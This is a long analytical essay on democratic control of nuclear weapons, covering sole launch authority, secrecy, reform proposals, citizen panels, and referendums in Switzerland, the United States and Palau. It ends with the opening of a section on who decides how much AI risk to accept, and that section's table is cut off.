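More time would not help much if citizens could not openly decide what they wanted. If most voters want nuclear weapons and are willing to use them in some circumstances, they can say so, which will probably make the threat more convincing. Voters who reject both the weapons and the threat can also say so, and elect a government to dismantle the arsenal. But many people might reasonably want to keep the threat and never carry it out, because firing the weapons would kill millions and save nobody. These voters can't announce their position without telling the enemy that the threat is empty.

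This makes it difficult to choose a representative. A candidate who would never fire has to sound exactly like one who would, so someone who votes for a firm-sounding candidate cannot know whether they are voting for a bluff or for a nuclear war. Van Buuren concludes that such a vote cannot count as consent to using the weapons. Voters who would accept nuclear use only in some cases face the same problem, because stating those cases publicly would show an enemy how far it could safely go.

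A British prime minister could promise voters to retaliate and then order the opposite in the letters of last resort, or do the reverse. Voters know who wrote the orders and roughly who the submarine captains are, but not what the orders are. Parliament could in theory debate and publish the instructions instead, which would make them an ordinary case of delegated authority. But if Parliament did not want the captains to retaliate, it would have to choose between publishing that instruction and keeping an effective threat.

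Falk feared that governments would use the needs of deterrence as a reason to suppress dissent, since an enemy who sees large protests may doubt a country's resolve. Van Buuren finds no nuclear-armed democracy that has formally restricted speech for this purpose. Israel censors discussion of its arsenal, but it does so because it does not officially admit to having one. Governments have instead kept the threat credible by giving the decision to one person, who can order a strike regardless of public opinion. An enemy then has to worry about the president's intentions even if every poll shows opposition to a strike, so citizens can argue freely, but only because their arguments do not bind anyone.

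The bluff matters most where the public wants the threat without the war. Many Americans in the surveys about Iran accepted a nuclear strike, so they may not be bluffing and could be open about that. Existential deterrence would solve the problem for everyone else, since a country that relied on the mere existence of its weapons could promise its citizens never to use them. But the citizens would have to believe the promise while hoping that the enemy did not. Van Buuren compares this to doublethink and considers it possible, though hard to sustain once people start debating it.

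### Accountability after a nuclear war

Citizens who cannot approve a decision in advance can often punish the government for it afterwards. A government that starts a foolish conventional war may face mutinies, protests or defeat at the next election, and the country usually survives. Even democracies defeated and occupied by a foreign power have become democracies again.

After an all-out nuclear war, there might be no election at which voters could remove their leaders. The attack would probably kill many of the leaders, judges and officials needed to hold anyone responsible. Survivors would be short of food, medicine and working infrastructure, and might be unable to organise any government for a long time. Citizens can withdraw their support during a long conventional war, but in a nuclear war only minutes might separate the first exchange from the second, which would be too little time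 for them to do so.

Survivors of a nuclear war might not know whom to blame. A leader who launched because of a false alarm would have started the war while believing that the enemy had. The records needed to establish what happened could be destroyed and the people who kept them killed, and any surviving decision-makers would have good reason to make their own role look better.

This argument applies mainly to war between nuclear-armed states. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without damage to its own institutions, and voters were free to judge Truman in 1948. If a president used a nuclear weapon against a country that could not retaliate, Congress could impeach him and a court might try him. Van Buuren accepts that accountability would not always fail, but she argues that any attack on a nuclear-armed enemy risks that failure because nobody can predict how far the retaliation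 will go. On this account, a country with nuclear weapons has given one official the means to end its democracy permanently.

Voters can still hold leaders to account for everything short of a war, if they hear about it. Scarry suggests that presidents should report in each State of the Union address how often they considered a nuclear option. Voters would then learn about a near miss within a year, rather than a generation later, and the details could remain secret.

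### Whose decision it is

So far the question has been whether a country's own citizens can control its weapons. But the demos, the set of people entitled to a say in a decision, may be much larger than the citizenry. Political theorists have proposed two main ways to define it. The all-affected principle includes everyone a decision affects, while the narrower all-subjected principle includes only the people a state coerces into following its rules.

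Decisions about nuclear weapons fall far short of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A large war could disrupt the climate and cause famine on every continent, and fallout from past tests has already crossed borders. Van Buuren calculates in The Loop that even if every American and every Russian could vote on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say. She also notes that in a war between India and Pakistan, one person would decide for India's 1.4 billion people.

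If this principle by itself makes nuclear weapons undemocratic, it seems to make most economic and foreign policy undemocratic too. American interest rates affect people in Brazil, but few people would call the United States undemocratic because Brazilians have no say over the Federal Reserve. A defender of the principle can answer that the size of the effect matters, and that a person whom a foreign government may kill has a better claim to a vote than a person whose mortgage it makes more expensive.

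The all-subjected principle avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to people who are coerced, and coercion includes threats. Van Buuren argues that a nuclear threat limits what foreign citizens can choose through their governments, just as a law against theft limits people who are never arrested. She cites Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine and an American policy that allowed nuclear use against states that broke their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She compares citizens of a dictatorship, who have few political choices to lose, to a teenage shoplifter who fears both the police and their parents. Each authority coerces the teenager, even though the other does too.

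A critic could reply that these threats are aimed at governments and are not laws for individuals. Van Buuren answers that deterrence works by holding the civilian population hostage, so it cannot separate a government from its people. This seems right for threats against cities but is less clear for a threat against a remote missile base, although the earlier estimates of deaths from purely "military" attacks suggest that the difference is often small.

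Allies under American protection are a harder case, because their governments agreed to the arrangement. In the 1980s the Dutch protested against nuclear weapons in the largest demonstrations in their history. Van Buuren reports that the weapons on Dutch territory were nonetheless replaced in secret. In 2020 the broadcaster NOS reported, based on secret American documents, that the Netherlands had had no say over the weapons.

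She concludes that such countries have alienated control and cannot take it back. That is too strong about membership, since a Dutch government could leave the alliance or ask for the weapons to be removed. But it is accurate about the decisions that matter most, because Dutch voters cannot remove an American president and could not object to the weapons being replaced when nobody had told them.

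The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how little influence countries without nuclear weapons have over those that own them. The nuclear-armed states and their allies have rejected the treaty, although polls in several allied countries have found high support for joining. That support might fall in a real debate, since most people know little about the subject and a group campaigning for the treaty published some of the polls. Even if voters in most countries agreed unanimously on a ban, they would have no means of applying it to the nine states that own the weapons.

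### The defence of sole authority

Supporters of sole authority can concede much of this and still think the alternatives are worse. A leader who must consult others may run out of time. An enemy who knows that several people must agree to a launch may take more risks in the hope that one of them will refuse. Supporters also see the president's control as a protection against generals, because if only an elected president can order a launch, no officer can lawfully start a nuclear war on his own judgment.

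The philosopher John Rawls thought liberal democracies should keep some nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states. Doyle suggests that Rawls might have put physical survival first because constitutional rights are of no use to a country that no longer exists. Doyle thinks this leaves democracies in a dilemma, since they would be subverting their constitution to save it.

The argument about generals is the most persuasive of these, but it supports only a rule that nobody may launch without the president, not one that lets the president launch alone. A government could require both a civilian order and a second civilian's agreement without giving officers any more power.

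Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, criticized sole authority but doubted that legislators could fix it. Writing on Arms Control Wonk in October 2016, he called any use of nuclear weapons essentially an authoritarian decision, even in a democracy. He also thought a ban on first use, or any similar action by Congress before or during a severe crisis, was "improbable if not unhelpful". Congress had often been unable to stop presidents from sending troops into ordinary wars, and in the worst cases it would have no time to act.

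Krepon thought the wisdom and temperament of the person in charge mattered most. Since no country can count on these, he wanted to support them with good communication between rivals and with arms control treaties, which he thought were eroding. American voters have sometimes treated temperament as a nuclear issue, notably in the elections of 1964 and 2016. They can probably judge temperament better than they can judge a targeting plan, but they choose a president only every four years. Dahl's objection to relying on a ruler's virtue also applies to elected rulers.

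Krepon's point about time is much weaker for first use, because Congress could have days to decide. His point about the weakness of Congress has held up better.

### Proposed reforms

The best-known American proposal would require a vote in Congress before first use. According to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have sponsored it in the current Congress as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. Resistbot's 2026 petition *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War* complained that no Republican in either chamber had cosponsored it.

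Markey also drafted a version as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025). It would forbid the government to spend money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president that an enemy had used nuclear weapons against the United States or certain allies.

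The president could therefore still retaliate alone. But the wording does not make clear whether missiles that have been detected but have not landed count as a nuclear strike. If they do not, the president would have to wait for the explosions, which would prevent a launch based on a false alarm. If they do, the two officials would have to judge the warning within minutes, under much the same pressure as the president.

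Existing law may already require Congress to vote in some cases. According to a legal analysis from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a punitive American strike on Russia for using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine would be illegal without authorisation from Congress, unless Russia was also attacking or about to attack the United States, its forces or its NATO allies. A statute would make the rule clearer to officers who had to decide whether an order was lawful.

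Requiring a second official's consent would be quicker than requiring a vote. The defence secretary is an obvious choice, but a president who expected a refusal could dismiss the secretary and appoint someone more agreeable. The vice president would be more independent, because the vice president is also elected and the president cannot dismiss them. Either official would have the power only to prevent a launch, which is much less dangerous than giving another person the power to order one. The drawbacks are a small delay and the possibility that an enemy would count on the two disagreeing.

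A policy of no first use would go further and rule out starting a nuclear war at all. It would remove the decision for which a president's sole authority is hardest to justify. Opponents worry about allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion. A president could also abandon the policy in a crisis if it were only a declaration, but would find a law harder to ignore.

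Other reforms would slow the process down. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argue in a proposal described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative that current procedures favour speed over consultation and belong to a different era. They want the United States and Russia to change their forces and policies so that leaders have more than minutes to decide. Krepon thought that time pressure weakened the case for missiles in fixed silos, because a president might feel obliged to launch them before losing them. These changes would help without requiring Congress to take part in any decision to launch.

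### Congress and the war with Iran

The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has shown how hard it is for Congress to restrain a president once fighting starts. In April President Donald Trump said that "a whole civilization will die tonight". By then the House and Senate had repeatedly failed to approve limits on his military authority (The Washington Times, 2026). In June both chambers voted to end American involvement, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. The resolution was nonbinding, and four Republican senators supported it (Roll Call, *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran*, 2026). The war went on, and American troops were still being killed and wounded months later (Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026). In September the House voted for limits a third time (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, 2026).

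The war also revived the debate over sole authority. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (May 2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott warned military and civilian leaders that Trump had many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

In October, Back from the Brink circulated a statement to Congress, *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), about what it called "multiple, troubling threats" of nuclear use after the midterm elections. More than 200 organisations joined the appeal, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). A few days later, the commentator Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might consider a nuclear strike, and people across the political spectrum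 called on him to rule one out, according to Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026).

Meanwhile the Pentagon was working to give the president more nuclear options, according to testimony by Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, that Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. Senators had heard about the effort at a closed hearing in September, but according to Klippenstein none of them mentioned it in public.

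These events support Krepon's low opinion of Congress, but they are a poor test of Markey's proposal. Congress had to act to stop the war with Iran, whereas Markey's rule would make a first strike illegal without its approval, so a divided or timid Congress would block the strike by doing nothing. The harder problem is passing such a law, because a president could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A president might also break the law, though officers would then have a much clearer reason to refuse the order.

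### Limits in the weapon and limits in the strategy

Van Buuren distinguishes between limits on democracy that come from the weapon itself and limits that come from beliefs about how to use it. The second kind can change even if a country keeps its arsenal.

| Limit on democratic control | Where it comes from | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides on retaliation | Belief that retaliation must be fast and nearly certain | Delayed or less certain retaliation |
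| One person decides on first use | Political choice, since there is usually time to consult | A law requiring wider consent |
| Leaders hide whether they would fire | Belief that a threat needs a convincing intention | Reliance on existential deterrence |
| Costs, accidents and plans stay secret | Very broad ideas of what secrecy protects | Secrecy limited to specific technical dangers |
| Citizens cannot stop a war once it starts | Speed, and the small number of people needed | Nothing short of disarmament |
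| No reliable accountability after a nuclear war | Destructive power | Nothing short of disarmament |
| Foreigners have no say | Global reach | Nothing short of disarmament or world government |

She concludes that nuclear weapons are always incompatible with full democracy, but that large improvements are possible. Her standard is stricter than Dahl's, since he never expected any state to meet his criteria completely. By his standard, the first four rows matter a great deal, because they cover nearly everything a government does with its weapons in peacetime. The president's power is delegated in that voters can remove the president at the next election, but it becomes alienated at the moment of a launch, when nobody can take it back.

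The table also changes what a government has to prove. According to van Buuren, a government that wants secrecy or sole authority should have to name the threat that each restriction protects against and explain how the restriction helps. Saying that nuclear weapons require these restrictions is not enough. If no such threat exists, or nuclear weapons do not help against it, the country could disarm. Its citizens would then control their own defence policy again, but would still have no vote in other countries whose missiles could reach them.

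## Citizen panels and popular votes on dangerous technology

Laws on launch authority would at most give a few more officials a say in the decision to fire. Dahl wanted to make the public itself more competent. No country has built the institutions he designed for this, but governments have tried smaller versions. In several places, people have also voted directly on questions about nuclear weapons or other dangerous technology.

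### Dahl's minipopulus

Dahl argues that a competent citizen should know which problems need government action, what the alternatives are, how likely each is to work, and how she ranks them by her own values, or else know whom she can trust to decide. He lists nuclear strategy, nuclear waste, genetic engineering and the federal deficit among the subjects too complex for most Americans to judge this way.

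Part of Dahl's remedy is better information. He imagines a citizen who uses an interactive television channel to find out what the main political issues are. She can see how a random sample of 1,600 citizens ranks them, what people like herself consider important, or which ones a commission of scholars has picked out. When she chooses an issue, she gets material at several levels of difficulty, in forms ranging from print to recorded dialogue and cartoons. The internet now carries far more than this channel would have, but without the supervision Dahl thought such a channel needed.

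The scholars' commissions would provide that supervision. Professional associations, such as those of economists and physicists, and bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences would appoint the members, and the government would have no say in the appointments. For each major issue, a commission would describe the alternatives, estimate their consequences, say how reliable the estimates were, and point out the values at stake. If enough citizens complained that it had left something out, it would have to deal with the omission.

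The minipopulus would consist of about a thousand randomly selected citizens who would serve for a year before a new group replaced them. One minipopulus might set the agenda while others each considered a single major issue. Members could meet by telecommunications, with help from a committee of scholars and a staff. At the end of the year, they would rank the main alternatives by preference.

Dahl meant this ranking to show what the public would prefer if everyone had learned as much as the members. It would not be law, so officials could still choose a different policy, but they would have to explain why. He hoped the resulting argument would inform the rest of the public.

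Dahl knew readers might suspect him of rejecting Plato's philosopher-kings only to bring them back as advisers. "I confess I worry about that danger," he wrote. He argued in defence that American scholarly associations are numerous, varied and about as independent as any organisations he knew, so any attempt to manipulate them would meet enormous opposition.

That protects the commissions from the government but does less to protect the public from the commissions. They would differ from guardians mainly in having no power to decide anything, but voters could not remove them, and they would draw up the list of alternatives. In the experiments on a nuclear strike against Iran, people's choices depended partly on which options they had seen earlier. Citizens could compare three lists of issues, but for the alternatives within each issue they would have only one commission's account and the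 right to complain about it.

Secrecy about nuclear weapons poses a further difficulty that Dahl's essay does not discuss. Most scholars who could speak freely would not have seen the war plans, and many of the specialists who had seen them would work for the government. A commission would therefore have to do without some of the most important information or get it from the officials it was supposed to check.

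### How well a panel can represent the public

Dahl's choice of a thousand members has a good statistical reason. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population favours a policy. If *n* people are drawn at random, the share of them who favour it will usually fall close to 60 per cent, and the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

- For 40 members, this is 1.96 × √0.006, or about 15 percentage points.
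- For 1,000 members, it is 1.96 × √0.00024, or about 3 percentage points.

In 95 of every 100 panels of 40, then, support would lie between about 45 and 75 per cent. In about one panel in eight, the supporters would not have a majority, even though they are a clear majority of the country. With 1,000 members, support would normally lie between 57 and 63 per cent, and the chance of losing the majority would be negligible. The Stanford political scientist Fishkin (2019) points out in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that the size of the country hardly matters, so a sample big enough for Belgium is also big enough for the United States.

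Governments have seldom followed Dahl's advice on size. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) examined the OECD's database of minipublics, which are randomly selected groups of citizens who deliberate. The median minipublic had 40 members, three-quarters had fewer than 78, and only six had more than 800.

Organisers often try to make up for small numbers by balancing the panel by traits such as age, sex and education. This avoids freak results, such as an all-male panel, but it cannot reproduce the population in miniature. Spada and Peixoto calculate that including just one person from every combination of five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes would take 1,250 people (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2), which is more than Dahl's whole minipopulus.

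A larger panel also does nothing about the people who refuse to join. In the 343 cases with usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4 per cent. At that rate, the organisers of a minipopulus would have to invite 25,000 people to find a thousand. Members would also have to serve for a year, while most assemblies ask for only a few weekends. People refuse because they are busy, dislike public meetings, doubt their own abilities or expect politicians to ignore the result. If any of these reasons is correlated with opinions about nuclear weapons, the panel will be biased whatever its size. People who expect politicians to ignore the result, for example, may also be unusually distrustful of the officials who run the arsenal.

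Making service compulsory would help, but perhaps less than expected. Spada and Peixoto note that American juries still tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the population, even though jury service is compulsory. Better incentives might also raise acceptance rates, which have reached 7.5 and 10 per cent for assemblies in Ireland.

Another common remedy is to require about 80 per cent of the panel to agree before it recommends anything, so that even a large sampling error is unlikely to turn a minority view into a recommendation. But the rule makes change harder, and in nuclear policy this would favour keeping whatever arsenal a country already had. It also comes too late to help if the panel has missed an important argument because the people who would have made it did not take part.

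Spada and Peixoto advocate minipublics themselves, but they would mostly stop claiming that the panels represent the public. They would instead argue that a panel can bring in people whom an existing process has demonstrably left out, and that an organised minority finds it hard to capture a body chosen by lot. By contrast, when the Obama White House invited the public to submit questions and vote on them online, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a pressure group.

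This more modest defence suits nuclear policy well. A weapons laboratory or a missile manufacturer can lobby a congressional committee for decades, but it cannot know in advance who will sit on a panel chosen by lot. Dahl would have to give up his claim that the minipopulus shows what an informed public would prefer, but he could still argue for having one.

### What deliberation changes

Surveys about nuclear strikes show what people choose after reading a short news story. Fishkin developed a method called Deliberative Polling to find out what people think after several days of study. The organisers survey a random sample, then bring its members together in small groups with trained moderators. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, and the participants question competing experts. At the end, the participants answer the survey again in private.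 Fishkin and his collaborators had used the method more than 100 times in 28 countries by 2019.

Some opinions changed a great deal. Eight polls of Texas electricity customers, starting in 1996, covered how the state should meet its electricity needs. The share willing to pay a bit more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. According to Fishkin, regulators and legislators used the results in decisions that took Texas from last to first among the states in wind power. Texas also has a lot of wind, so the polls probably explain only part of that rise.

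A 2017 Mongolian law required a deliberative poll before parliament could consider amending the constitution. Nearly 700 citizens spent a long weekend discussing 18 proposals. Support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61 to 30 per cent, though members of both main parties had backed the idea. Support for having parliament and other officials choose the president changed little, from 37 to 33 per cent. More than 80 per cent supported measures to protect judges and civil servants from political interference.

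The closest case to Dahl's concerns came from South Korea, where citizens decided a technical question with enormous sums of money at stake. President Moon Jae-in's government generally opposed nuclear power but had inherited two half-built reactors, and it let a deliberative poll decide what to do with them. After several days, 59.5 per cent of the nearly 500 participants voted to finish the reactors, and the government complied, though it had not wanted that result. The margin of error for a sample of that size is a little over 4 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the majority.

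These results show that ordinary people will study a complicated subject and change their minds, but not that their new opinions are better. Fishkin does not count a change of opinion as a sign of success. He is also describing his own invention, and he naturally picks cases in which it worked. None of these polls was about nuclear weapons.

A smaller experiment in Australia shows that interested parties can refuse to give evidence to a citizen panel. *Random selection of citizens for technological decision making* (Carson and Martin, 2002) describes a citizens' jury on whether shoppers in New South Wales should pay a refundable deposit on bottles. The organisers wrote to 2,000 households, received 142 offers to take part and chose 11 people. One juror opposed the deposit at the start and four were unsure, but after three days nobody opposed it and only one was unsure. The soft-drink industry,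 which had lobbied against the deposit, had refused at the last minute to send witnesses, so the jurors relied on independent presentations of both sides' views. A defence ministry could also refuse to appear before a jury, and it could cite national security as its reason.

Carson and Martin think that citizens can usually deal with the most important parts of a technical issue. Most people don't understand how a jet engine works, but they can still decide whether to build an airport near a city. The same is true of many nuclear questions, including the choice of targets.

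Panel verdicts also need careful interpretation because members' opinions are no longer independent once they talk to one another. A persuasive member or a poor moderator can push the whole group in one direction, so another panel chosen in the same way might reach a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto say the only way to average out such accidents is to run several panels on the same question and combine the results, which they believe nobody has yet done. Dahl also wanted more than one minipopulus, but he would have given each a different issue.

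### Whether other citizens should follow a panel

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection, which would apply even to a perfectly representative panel. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that giving such panels the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less democratic, because everyone else would have to obey them without having thought the matter through. She calls this "blind deference".

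Supporters of panels answer that the members resemble the rest of the public, so they reach the conclusions the public would have reached. *Introduction* (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017), an overview of a journal issue on deliberation, summarises a critic's reply. Large panels normally end with a majority and a minority, and citizens who did not take part cannot know which side they would have joined, so they have no reason to treat the majority's view as their own. On a South Korean panel about nuclear reactors, for instance, two in five participants still opposed the reactors after hearing the evidence.

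Fishkin and Mansbridge, who suggest that elected officials might delegate some responsibility to a panel, ask in return why people who accept the decisions of majorities that have not deliberated should refuse to take seriously a majority that has. The question is reasonable, but people who lose an election had a vote and can campaign to reverse the result next time, whereas citizens outside a panel had no vote, and the panel has disbanded by the time they object.

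A binding panel would thus resemble guardians in that the public could not remove it. Unlike guardians, its members would claim no special knowledge or virtue and would leave when their term ended. If a government set up the panel and could overrule it later, as in South Korea, voters could still hold the government responsible for the outcome. Voters would then delegate authority to the government, which would delegate it to the panel.

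Lafont's objection mostly does not apply to Dahl's minipopulus, because it only advises. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont defends panels that help other citizens make up their own minds as more democratic than panels with power. She also compares the idea that panel members can speak for everyone to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. Dahl comes close to the first idea when he says the minipopulus would represent what an informed public would prefer. His rule that officials must answer a panel fits her view much better, because it gives the public an argument to judge.

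### The Swiss votes on nuclear arms

Switzerland avoided this problem by holding binding national votes. Citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures, and the amendment passes if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states) support it.

In 1957 a government study commission recommended preparing to acquire nuclear weapons for the Swiss army. In July 1958 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, issued a statement that many people took as a decision to acquire them. The Council soon said it had only decided to keep studying the question. Peace campaigners collected 72,807 valid signatures for an amendment that would ban the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons on Swiss soil.

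*Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010), a short history of the vote, describes a fairly thorough debate. Supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide and said a bomb would make a small country a target. Opponents thought a ban premature because they expected small and "clean" nuclear weapons soon, and they argued such weapons would deter an attack. The Federal Council did not think the weapons would put the country's population in much more danger than a conventional war would.

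According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1962), 286,895 people voted for the ban on 1 April 1962 and 537,138 voted against it. The ban won 34.8 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 55.6 per cent. Only Ticino and three French-speaking cantons accepted it, led by Neuchâtel with 70.7 per cent in favour.

The Social Democrats had meanwhile proposed a compromise amendment that would not ban nuclear weapons but would require a popular vote on any decision to equip the army with them. Voting on this amendment was very close to voting on guardianship itself. Bolliger (2010), in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, reports that the party thought it a betrayal of democracy to let people vote on secondary matters but not on this one. It also complained that politicians often followed the army's leaders and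 experts uncritically.

Opponents asked voters to trust their politicians, arguing that the people could not decide military questions quickly enough and that nobody could fully inform them without giving away secrets. The speed argument was weak because acquiring weapons takes years. The secrecy argument was better, but, as with Truman's hydrogen bomb, the main question did not depend on secret designs.

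The amendment failed on 26 May 1963 by 451,238 votes to 274,061, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1963). Support had risen slightly, to 37.8 per cent, but turnout had dropped to 48.8 per cent, so the milder proposal won fewer votes than the ban.

The Swiss had therefore chosen to leave the decision to parliament. This was delegation in a much fuller sense than the British or French public had been offered, because Swiss voters knew the question, heard both sides and could reopen it with another petition. A supporter of democracy has no obvious reason to object when a people openly decides to let its representatives choose and can reverse that decision.

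But the voters had left the decision to parliament, and much of the work was done in secret. SwissCommunity, a website for Swiss citizens abroad, reports that in spring 1964 a working group in the defence ministry drew up a secret plan to obtain 50 atomic bombs and later another 200. The group also favoured nuclear tests inside Switzerland. The campaign had been about whether to allow "small" weapons, which hardly prepared voters for such a plan. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, but the government did not officially close the secret programme until 1988. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, by the government historian Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), chronicles the programme's last two decades.

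Swiss campaigners raised the subject again in December 2025, when they submitted 105,674 valid signatures for an amendment that would require Switzerland to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, recommended that voters reject the amendment, calling membership purely symbolic and possibly harmful to the country's security. The people and the cantons will make the final decision.

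### The American freeze ballots

The United States has no national referendum, so campaigners for a nuclear freeze used state and local ones. They wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. In 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties. Nine of the ten states approved it, and Arizona rejected it. It won just over 52 per cent of the vote in California, where the Reagan administration campaigned hard against it.

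None of these votes bound the federal government, because states have no authority over the arsenal. California's measure only required the governor to write to the president and other officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. The freeze would also have needed Soviet consent.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. Reagan, who opposed the freeze throughout, won 49 states in the 1984 election. Many people who had supported the freeze probably voted for him, since voters in an election have to judge a candidate's whole record. The 1982 freeze referendums had given them a rare chance to vote on nuclear policy alone.

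The campaign may still have had some influence. Reagan became much more interested in negotiation, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's change of policy was at least as important, and it is hard to separate the effect of American votes from the other events of those years.

### Palau's nuclear-free constitution

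Voters in Palau, a group of Pacific islands with about 15,000 people, had far more legal power. In 1979 they approved a constitution that banned the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear weapons in their territory unless three-quarters of voters in a referendum approved. The United States, which then administered the islands on behalf of the United Nations, objected because it wanted access for ships and aircraft that might carry such weapons. Voters rejected a revised constitution without the nuclear restrictions, and in 1980 they approved the original again.

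The dispute moved to the Compact of Free Association, an agreement that offered Palau self-government and substantial American aid in return for military rights. Because of the nuclear clause, the compact needed 75 per cent of the vote. Between 1983 and 1990 the islanders voted on it seven times. It failed each time, with roughly 60 to 73 per cent in favour.

In August 1987 Palau's government held a vote to lower the threshold for approving the compact with the United States. Opponents who challenged the change in court faced threats and violence, but the courts eventually ruled it invalid. A new amendment in 1992 allowed a simple majority to approve the compact, and in November 1993 about 68 per cent of voters did. The compact took effect the following October. It forbids the United States to use, test or store nuclear weapons in Palau, but allows American ships and aircraft to enter without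 the United States having to say whether they carry any.

Most voters had wanted the compact from the beginning, although there is some truth in the view that a large people wore down a small one. Palau depended heavily on the government asking for the concession, and the compact's supporters needed to win only one of the repeated votes. However, the three-quarters rule gave one vote against the compact as much weight as three in favour, which is hard to square with Dahl's criterion of voting equality. Someone who values majority rule could reasonably see the 1992 amendment as the moment when the majority finally got its way.

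The rule held up a superpower for a decade and forced the compact's supporters to keep making their case in public. It was weaker afterwards, because Palauans have no way to find out whether a visiting submarine is keeping to the spirit of their constitution.

### The Cambridge review board

Citizens kept the most control in the case of recombinant DNA, a technique scientists developed in the 1970s to combine genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that it could spread antibiotic resistance or put cancer-causing genes into harmless bacteria. They called a voluntary halt to the research, and in February 1975 a group made up almost entirely of life scientists proposed safety rules at a meeting at Asilomar, California. Federal guidelines for publicly funded research followed in June 1976.

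The people who lived near the laboratories had taken no part in this. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research the evening the guidelines came out. Scientists at Harvard and MIT wanted to do the research in the city. Vellucci said, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake."

The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members did not work on recombinant DNA. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, heard scientists explain their plans to people with no training in the subject, and held debates on rival safety proposals. The scientists had a strong incentive to cooperate because the city threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the council.

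The board decided that the research could go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal government required. Residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The board could only make recommendations, but in February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that made the rules binding in Cambridge. Several other university towns held similar reviews, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines.

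The experts' worst fears about an ignorant public did not come true, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the trust that made this possible, though having Harvard and MIT in the city must also have helped a great deal.

This was a much easier problem than nuclear weapons. The research was not secret, the laboratories could not easily move, and the city had the legal power to close them. If the board had been too strict, it would mainly have delayed research. But the scientific questions were difficult, and people in 1976 thought the possible harms included an epidemic that could spread far beyond the city.

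### How citizens lost control again

In each of these places, people who did not run the technology put a question about it on the public agenda, a power Dahl considered as important as the vote itself. They also had months or years to argue, and they could understand the choice without secret information, as people can with most peacetime nuclear decisions.

Problems usually arose after the vote. American officials could ignore the freeze ballots, which had no legal force. Palau's clause was legally binding, but the government could keep calling new votes, and nobody could inspect the ships. Swiss voters trusted parliament with the decision, but a working group in the defence ministry quietly made its own plans.

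Dahl's rule that officials must explain their disagreements would not have helped much. Reagan explained many times why he opposed the freeze. The Swiss working group would have had nothing to explain, because no one outside knew there was a plan to disagree with.

Cambridge did better partly because its residents asked for inspections as well as rules. A country could do something similar for nuclear weapons by giving a few people security clearance and requiring them to report publicly, in general terms, whether officials were following the policy that voters or legislators had approved. The American Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had similar access, but its members stayed for years and became some of the arsenal's strongest supporters. Members of Dahl's minipopulus would serve for only a year, which would give them less time to become insiders but also less time to learn where to look.

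## Who decides how much AI risk to accept

Anyone who releases a powerful AI model accepts some risk on behalf of other people. Governments have owned nuclear weapons from the start, but private companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The US government had little say in whether companies released them until June 2026, when it began to intervene, mostly without new laws.

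In late 2026, different people held the power to make each of the main decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Legal basis | What the public sees | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The company | None needed | Usually nothing until the release | The company |
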